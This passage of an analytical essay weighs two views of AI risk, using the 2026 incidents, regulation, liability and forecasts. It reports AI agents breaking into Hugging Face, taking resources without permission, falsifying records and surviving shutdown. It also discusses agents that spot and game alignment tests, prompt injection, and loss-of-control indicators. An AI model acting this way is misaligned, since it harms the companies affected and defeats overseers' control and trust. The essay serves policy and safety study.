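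That gap can be closed. Kapoor and Narayanan now want standards for how AI companies govern themselves, which they hope will end the industry's habit of moving fast and breaking things. With this addition, the ordinary-risk view is that familiar remedies can manage the risks of agents if somebody makes companies use them. It no longer includes a prediction that companies will do so unprompted, so readers who want a forecast have to judge how likely outside pressure is and how soon it will come.

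The history of ordinary technology gives mixed guidance on whether safeguards will be applied. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, by the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), treats an early period of "safety chaos" as normal and gives American coal mining as an example. In 1907 an explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, killed more than 360 miners. Congress created a Bureau of Mines three years later, but federal inspectors had no right to enter coal mines until 1941. Even when the remedies are known, people can keep dying for decades before anyone enforces them. The country survived its mining disasters and could learn from them. Supporters of the threshold view doubt that this would be true of a disaster involving very capable agents.

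### Thompson's case for extraordinary measures

Thompson admires *AI as Normal Technology* and accepts its account of jobs and growth. At the time of writing, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment and pay were rising for radiologists, who had seemed vulnerable to automation. Thompson is much less reassured about AI's dangers.

According to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary, Thompson argues that every general-purpose technology brings risks that earlier patterns do not reveal, and that AI is worse because it can develop abilities its own developers did not foresee. Thompson concludes that this "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" that stop companies from selling products it considers too dangerous. Thompson also raises the possibility of AI that builds better AI, noting that cars never turned themselves into fighter jets.

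Unforeseen abilities make it hard to defend against a list of specific dangers, but they are also a difficulty for Thompson. A government cannot write a precise rule against an ability it cannot predict. It would have to either hold back every model above some general level of ability, including those that would prove harmless, or test each model and hope that the tests reveal what matters.

Kapoor and Narayanan answered in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They note that Thompson is vague about which restrictions would be justified, so the measures they criticise are largely their own guess at what such a policy would require. They treat "extraordinary" as a matter of degree and give three marks of it:

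- The measure is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harm that somebody expects, before any harm has happened.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. Kapoor and Narayanan place chip export controls near the modest end of the range, along with voluntary testing before release, which was only a rumour when they wrote. In June, Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) described an order of this kind. Developers could give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks, but the agencies could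 not block a release.

The three marks suit the problem Kapoor and Narayanan had in mind, people misusing AI, but they are a much weaker objection to rules on a developer's own tests. OpenAI launched the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a rule requiring it to monitor such tests would restrict the responsible party and respond to harm that had already occurred. If Congress passed the rule in the ordinary way, it would have none of the marks. Kapoor and Narayanan also favour a law obliging sellers of synthetic DNA to screen every order. That law is precautionary and burdens companies that have hurt nobody, but it is still sensible because the burden is small. The marks show what form a restriction takes, but a government also has to consider how burdensome it is and how much harm it would prevent.

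### Resilience against nonproliferation

The larger disagreement is about where to put the defences. Nonproliferation restricts who can build or obtain capable AI, while resilience strengthens whatever an attack would hit. Kapoor and Narayanan object that nonproliferation depends on a single barrier. Keeping nuclear weapons from spreading took a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it was feasible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, since the methods for building it are widely known, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the best models are at most a few months ahead of those available to the public.

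To maintain that barrier, a government would have to license new models, restrict those whose weights anyone can download, and perhaps limit what researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance how far they would go. They also warn that one discovery that made training much cheaper could break the barrier, and that the damage would be worse if society had neglected its other defences.

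Kapoor and Narayanan take their historical examples from the internet's early years. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions online. The law that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software, proposed requiring a backdoor for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action later undid these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. But encryption is a favourable comparison for AI, because it is mainly a means of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan also mention a counterexample, in which the public accepted wider FBI surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

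Kapoor and Narayanan may also undervalue a delay of a few months. If owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines each month, as in the earlier example about worms, a three-month delay before attackers get a new model leaves an eighth of those machines vulnerable. The two policies can therefore support each other if defenders use the time. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, saying that testing before release could help defenders prepare. Their stronger point is that a delay helps little if nobody installs patches.

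The summer's incidents also made it clearer that resilience can help where restrictions on who may obtain AI would not. Such restrictions would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, because any licensing system would almost certainly have approved OpenAI, but better defences at Hugging Face might have. Kapoor and Narayanan's recommendations include paying people who report security flaws and using AI to help test security at schools, hospitals and power grids as well as technology companies. For biological weapons, they want better tracking of dangerous materials, and trials in which trusted experts look for gaps in the defences by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help.

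Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have done too little to build resilience, and call the record "underwhelming". Building it requires money from Congress, cooperation between agencies and action by thousands of local organisations, and they think decades of accumulated vetoes and procedures have left the US government bad at such work. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures both camps support, such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers. Restricting a few AI companies is easier, because the president can do it alone, and more satisfying, because the burden falls on those who created the risk.

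This concession weakens their case more than they admit. Policies should be compared by what governments are likely to deliver, and an unfunded security programme does not protect a hospital. But a licensing regime would also need the same government to do competent work for many years. The two authors expect that policymakers who do not invest heavily in resilience will have to take extraordinary measures that cost more and work less well. This forecast brings them close to Thompson's position, though they regard such measures as a failure rather than, as Thompson does, a duty.

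### Liability and its limits

The incidents were an obvious test case for Kapoor and Narayanan's proposal on liability. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, urge investigators to begin with what managers decided. If investigators begin with why the model behaved as it did, they make it easier for the company to argue in its defence that the attack was strange and unforeseeable.

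Much of Nguyen and colleagues' evidence is a timeline of 64 days, from the first internal warning in late May to the end of July. OpenAI confirmed its models' role on 20 July. It did not shut down the research models until 23 July, stopped training and running them on 25 July, and found one last copy still active on 29 July. Any plan for controlling agents assumes that the operator can switch them off, and OpenAI took nine days to do so after it knew what had happened. Nguyen and colleagues also report that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes, and they consider the firings telling.

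They overstate the evidence when they write that nothing suggests the agents "could not be controlled". METR did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so there is little evidence either way. Their legal argument does not need the claim, because a court could rule on OpenAI's negligence without deciding whether stronger agents could be contained. It would ask whether OpenAI had taken reasonable precautions and, if not, whether that failure caused the damage.

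A simple calculation, again with invented numbers, shows the limits of liability. If a careless test has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of damage, a company that expects to pay in full has reason to spend up to $100,000 to prevent it. Liability gives it no reason to spend more, even if the same carelessness with next year's agents could be disastrous. If the possible damage is instead $500 billion and the company could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt, its owners would bear only a tenth of the harm, so they have too little reason to prevent it. Liability therefore works best on moderate, repeated damage that somebody can trace to its source, and does least to prevent the catastrophes that most worry the threshold camp.

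### The official inquiries

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. CBS News reported in mid-October that the agency had started the inquiry in the summer and was demanding documents (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The demands run to 50 pages for each company (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). On 26 October the agency also ordered Anthropic executives to testify, and said that people at other AI companies had received similar orders.

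The FTC is relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, which is better suited to a company that misled customers about its safeguards than to one whose test agents broke into another business. But Anthropic has told investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change its models, so the threat of enforcement may affect behaviour before any ruling. Nguyen and colleagues noted that by early November a Senate subcommittee was also investigating the Hugging Face attack. Several state attorneys general were investigating it jointly, and those of Alabama, California, Florida and Montana had each begun their own inquiries.

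The FTC inquiry also covers METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). Outside evaluators work largely by invitation, and an investigation of one could make others less willing to take on such work.

### Amodei's call to "pace the frontier"

OpenAI tightened its monitoring after the attack, and in late September it delayed its newest model over safety concerns, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive argued that the whole industry should slow down.

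Amodei (2026) gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. Second, although the Hugging Face attack did little harm, he thinks more capable agents with similar misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

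Amodei proposes three steps that stop short of halting training. First, outside evaluators with the same continuing access as employees would check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about misbehaving agents, but that with today's models even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

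Anthropic committed only to letting outside evaluators watch it, and any slowdown would wait until competitors and governments join. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority, while Anthropic's evaluators would be there because Anthropic allows it. The commitment is still valuable because it addresses the gap that Kapoor and Narayanan found in their own argument, the lack of outside pressure during development. Two days after the essay appeared, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that leaders of other large AI companies had also joined the call.

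### Voluntary commitments at the White House

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord with President Trump. They promised strong internal controls, independent auditors and board committees to review the auditors' findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Under its text, laws might follow "over time".

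Trump then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that its first action followed an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. By mid-October the task force had told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). If companies comply, the authorities should no longer have to wait four months to learn from volunteers about an attack like the one on RubyGems. The FTC's chairman helps lead the task force, so he is negotiating promises with companies that his agency is investigating.

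Under deadlines the companies accepted in early December, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its independent board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that these commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

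The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the standards have to exist, and each company will write its own standards. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, and that arrangement failed at Enron, an energy company whose auditor approved misleading accounts. Congress responded in 2002 by setting up a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The accord doesn't provide for anyone to inspect AI auditors, and a company that misses one of the new deadlines will not be breaking any law.

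## What each side says would change its mind

Whether governments can safely let AI companies write their own standards depends partly on which view of agents is right. People on both sides have named evidence that would change their minds. Narayanan discussed several possible observations with Cotra in April 2025, and he and Kapoor made two predictions about the limits of AI in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that month. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article by the two teams, appeared in Asterisk in November 2025. In his 2026 conference lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan attached a condition to the whole normal-technology framework. On the other side, *AI 2027* contains dated forecasts, which Lifland went through on AXRP.

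| Observation | Who named it, and when | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose assistant that works out of the box, or a reliable one that costs too much to sell | Cotra proposed both and Narayanan accepted them, April 2025 | Disputable: agents do much more than in 2025, but often fail when they repeat a task |
| A real-world skill that AI learns almost entirely in a laboratory | Narayanan, April 2025 | Partly met, for hacking |
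| AI helps cyberattackers more than defenders as it improves | Narayanan, April 2025 | Kapoor and Narayanan called this plausible in September 2026 |
| AI companies let AI make decisions across the business | Cotra proposed it and Narayanan accepted it, April 2025 | Much delegated work, but little public sign of delegated authority |
| AI clearly beats trained people at forecasting events such as elections | Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025 | Open: skilled forecasters still led in October 2025 |
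| AI clearly beats trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest | Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025 | Untested, though AI beats experts at changing opinions and raising donations |
| AI that can do virtually everything people can, built and deployed within ten years | Kapoor and Narayanan, November 2025 | Not yet, and the period runs to 2035 |
| A discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement | Narayanan, July 2026 | One measure of progress steepened in early 2026, for disputed reasons |
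| AI makes AI software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 and comes close to automating coding by early 2027 | The *AI 2027* authors, April 2025 | The speed-up may have happened, and the automation is not due yet |
| New skills keep requiring large amounts of data from each job, which would reassure Cotra | Cotra, April 2025 | Mixed |

Most of these observations concern the pace of progress. An assistant that booked flights perfectly would show AI was improving faster than Narayanan expected, but it might be easier to control than today's agents. Only the cyberattack observation comes close to testing whether safeguards hold against an agent that looks for ways around them.

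### What the two teams agree on

The joint article grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found none.

The article uses "strong AGI" for AI that matches the best people at virtually everything, but works faster and more cheaply. The *AI 2027* side broadly agrees that AI is a normal technology until such a system exists, though it thinks AI may stop being normal shortly before then. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful.

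Both teams thought AI might match human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, so high scores do little to favour either view. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. Both teams also expected that AI would not be making independent scientific discoveries by early 2029. That forecast already looks doubtful, and both teams have to explain why AI solved several famous open problems in mathematics during 2026.

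Both sides agree that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not give current systems autonomous control of things like data centres or nuclear weapons. They would require developers to disclose their safety measures, have independent auditors examine models during and after training, and strengthen protections for whistleblowers. They also want governments to build up their own expertise and watch for rapid improvement that a company keeps secret.

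The two sides still disagree about how long control can work without alignment, and about whether a company can build strong AGI in a laboratory. Kapoor and Narayanan think building it would require long interaction with the real world, which limits the pace, and they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland think strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Their median forecasts in the article were 2030, 2033 and 2035, respectively, compared with 2028, 2031 and 2031 when they published *AI 2027* seven months earlier.

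### What would move the *AI 2027* authors

The joint article doesn't list observations that would persuade the *AI 2027* authors of the ordinary-risk view. They have responded to evidence, though, and attribute their later median forecasts to events as well as a better forecasting model. Their scenario has coding almost fully automated in early 2027, so a long delay should shift their views further. They also consider some benchmarks of AI research tasks important evidence of how close that automation is. If agents reached top scores on those benchmarks and research hardly sped up, the *AI 2027* authors would have to explain why.

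Another possible test comes from a public debate in May 2025. According to dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Kapoor expected monitoring and checking AI to become a lasting part of human work, while Lifland thought people would do it only briefly before AI took it over. Lifland's expectation would look wrong if human overseers were still catching important mistakes years after agents had become better than people at most of the work.

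*AI 2027* already accepts that control can work on weaker systems, so even ten years of successful control would be little evidence about a superhuman agent. Its defenders could always reply that the agents were not yet capable enough. After a failure, Kapoor and Narayanan could similarly reply that companies had invested too little in control. Both views are therefore hardest to refute on the most important question, whether superhuman agents can be controlled.

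### An assistant, a laboratory and a company that defers to AI

Cotra asked Narayanan about a fairly general assistant that could send emails and book flights well enough that he would want to use it. He said its arrival in 2025 or 2026 would be "a big shift". He saw about half a dozen barriers, including cost, unreliability and prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions for the agent in a web page or an email. If developers overcame them all within a year or two, even for one application, he would want to know how. An agent that was reliable but too slow and expensive to sell would also convince him, because he expects costs to fall.

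Neither of them said how many wrong bookings a user should accept, so people can disagree about whether an agent passes. The reliability measurements by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues suggest that models released up to mid-2026 would fail a strict version of the test, since they often could not repeat a task they had already completed.

Narayanan thinks AI has to learn many skills by doing real work, so he would be most convinced by an experiment in which AI learned a real-world skill mostly in the laboratory. He suggested driving, planning a wedding, or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client.

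Hacking now partly meets this test, because OpenAI's agents went from an exercise to breaking into a real company. But a practice server runs much the same software as a real one, and an agent loses almost nothing when an attempt fails. Agents have no similarly close copy of a wedding to practice on. The attack is good evidence that skills transfer when practice closely resembles the real task, and weaker evidence about the rest of the economy. Cotra would be reassured if AI needed vast amounts of data for each job, because harm would then appear in small forms first and people would have many chances to respond.

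Cotra also asked what Narayanan would think if he could see inside AI companies and found AI systems working at the level of team leaders, handling purchases and moving large sums. He said this would be "really strong evidence" and would change many of his views. OpenAI's figures on delegated tasks now give outsiders a limited view of this. They show heavy use of AI under human direction, which is less autonomy than Cotra described.

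Narayanan now treats the cyber condition as close to being met. In 2025 he said that if better AI favoured attackers over defenders, it would convince him that there was some level of capability at which people should consider "where to apply the brakes". He saw no evidence of such a shift in any domain at the time. By September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan thought such a shift plausible, but they responded mainly with calls for better control and stronger defences. They came closest to calling for brakes when they described governance standards for AI companies as a way to pace the frontier. Narayanan had wanted to measure the balance with contests between automated attackers and defenders, like one that the American defence research agency DARPA ran until 2016. Without such a measurement, he and his critics will have trouble agreeing on whether the condition has been met.

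### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interest. Both predictions come from their view that AI will rarely surpass people at real tasks as completely as it has at chess. They think chance limits how well anyone can predict an election, and that trained people are already near that limit.

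*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on persuasion. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people, most of whom rated their agreement with a policy before and after a text conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it 4.6 points more. After practising twice against the AI that had beaten them, returning debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

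None of this tests the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. People lose nothing by changing an opinion in a survey. They do lose money by giving to charity, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier experiment in which people gave up a £20 bonus, arguing that people often donate voluntarily. A proper test might pay participants to protect a password in a mock company and measure whether AI persuades more of them to give it up, and lose the payment, than a skilled human fraudster does.

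The results weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. If trained persuaders were near the limit of what is possible, AI should not have beaten world champions so easily. AI won by writing more and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas, but persuasion by text seems to be an exception.

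They had also said it was unclear how much their predictions should allow for minor human limits, such as a persuader's limited patience. A defender could attribute the AI's advantage to those limits. But agents outside the laboratory will write at their own speed, so allowing for the limits would excuse a failed prediction without making anyone safer.

The prediction about forecasting is harder to judge. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a contest called ForecastBench, in which people and models answer the same questions about future events. In October 2025 its superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, were still ahead of every model, but a straight-line projection showed the best models catching up in about November 2026. Models have improved greatly since then. The prediction allows for ties and concerns geopolitical events in particular, so catching up would not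 refute it, but a clear and repeated lead over teams of trained forecasters would.

### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

In July 2026, Narayanan said that the normal-technology framework was correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity arrived, for example through recursive self-improvement. He took the possibility seriously but wasn't very worried about it, because he thought no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. His reason concerns jobs, but an agent that improved quickly inside one company could be dangerous well before it affected employment.

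Four months later, OpenAI published data that bear on this condition: the pretraining loss of 13 models released since 2022. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text after the first stage of its training. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about seven times as fast after that, by about 0.156 a year.

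The break in the trend doesn't show that AI caused it. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a more ordinary explanation, in which OpenAI failed for two years to scale up this stage of training, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research at once and trained a series of larger models on computing power it already had. gw does not claim to know that this is true, but considers it the default until another explanation proves better.

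Broader measures of capability add to the doubt, since two general indices show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR suggests, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how much they gain from writing more text as they work. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the loss also leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Progress can also speed up without self-improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

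Direct evidence of AI speeding up research is thin. In July, METR (2026) cited two estimates, based on researchers' own reports, that AI made them about four times and about twice as productive. The sources of both estimates urged great caution. The estimates measure researchers' productivity, so although both exceed 1.5, they don't show whether AI software was improving 1.5 times as fast by early 2026, as *AI 2027* forecast. A researcher who writes code twice as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

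If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and spare computing power. If AI is driving the improvement, the steep fall should continue or get steeper. Another year of data would help decide between the two explanations, provided OpenAI keeps publishing.

Such figures may also meet Narayanan's 2025 demand that people who want intervention propose something outsiders can observe continuously. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that AI companies should use the loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Kaplan, who holds the equivalent post at Anthropic, explains that each company would set limits based partly on the loss and would not cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Narayanan also wanted the measure to be tied to the real world, which the loss is not.

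Well-informed people draw very different conclusions from the events of 2026. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Christiano, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* in November that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel had thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Two weeks later, in a debate on Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of about 2040 for full automation. This longer forecast offers little reassurance, because Erdil still gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

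### What Kapoor and Narayanan revised

In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that they had neglected the risks of development and testing, trusted companies too much and underestimated how fast agents could improve at hacking. They maintain that many of their distinctive claims have held up, above all the continuity hypothesis, because people learned of the agents' behaviour before it did serious harm. They add that the public reacted fiercely even though the damage was small, and they credit the AI safety community with keeping pressure on companies.

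The reaction matters because a warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. The hypothesis is hard to refute, because if no warning came, Narayanan would most likely blame too little measurement. A fairer test would be to agree beforehand on what to measure. The hypothesis would then fail if a serious incident occurred and none of those measures had changed.

Alignment tests, an obvious thing to measure, are becoming less useful as a source of warnings. In METR's *Notes*, three researchers describe an experiment in which AI agents explored 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell them apart, often because a setting looked fake or a temptation looked planted. Alignment tests may therefore miss the minor forms of dangerous behaviour that the hypothesis relies on.

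### Why one incident can suit both sides

Suppose the ordinary-risk view gave a 60% chance that something like the Hugging Face attack would happen in 2026, because companies are careless. Suppose the threshold view gave it 80%, because capable agents look for gaps. Both sides could truthfully say that they had expected it. Someone who started with even odds between the two views should now give the threshold view a probability of

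0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57%.

That is a small change for such a dramatic event. Ten independent incidents with the same odds would raise the figure to about 95%, but the incidents of 2026 were far from independent. Several came from the same company, and similar training and weak monitoring may have contributed to many of them, so counting each one as fresh evidence would exaggerate the case.

An observation distinguishes the two views better if one of them makes it very unlikely. One example would be a company putting each new model through the same containment trial and finding that each repair lasted less time than the one before. For this to count, the company would have to publish its safeguards, its spending on control and the number of escapes it expected in advance, and outside auditors would have to confirm that the monitors were on and the network was closed.

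Suppose that result has a 5% chance under the ordinary-risk view and a 50% chance under the threshold view. Someone who began with the two views equally likely would put the threshold view at about 91% after seeing the result, but a clean record, without that result, would lower it only to about 34%. A clean record would be even weaker evidence if agents behave well when they suspect a test. If that made the chance of a clean record 80% under the threshold view, a clean record would lower the probability of that view only to about 46%.

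These numbers are invented, but the two teams could supply real ones. They said in the joint article that they were working on metrics to tell their two futures apart. If each team gave a probability for each result before the trial, neither could claim afterwards to have expected whatever happened.

### A scale of warning levels

In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (February 2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly tried to define in advance how to judge the severity of the problem, adapting a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for attacks. They list seven signs of trouble, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and combine them into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the signs appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers consistent patterns across several uses. Level 4 involves widespread incidents,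 deliberate concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work.

The scale's most important boundary is between Levels 3 and 4. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that it depends on whether people can still reverse what is happening. The scale's designers expect loss of control to develop gradually, as Narayanan does, but they also mark a point beyond which ordinary intervention may fail, as the other side does. They declined to say which level applied when they wrote.

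The Hugging Face attack is hard to place on this scale. It began in a test, which suggests Level 1, but it reached another company's live systems. The agents acquired resources without permission, falsified records and did measurable harm, which suggests Level 4. But Hugging Face shut them out, and OpenAI rebuilt its cluster and withdrew the model. People could therefore reverse most of the damage, which suggests Level 3. The scale's designers seem to have assumed that tests stay separate from the real world, an assumption Kapoor and Narayanan had to give up.

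Even a precise level would not settle the dispute, because careless companies and uncontrollable agents could both raise it. Someone would have to record which safeguards were running during each incident to distinguish these two causes, and the lower levels of the scale do not require that.
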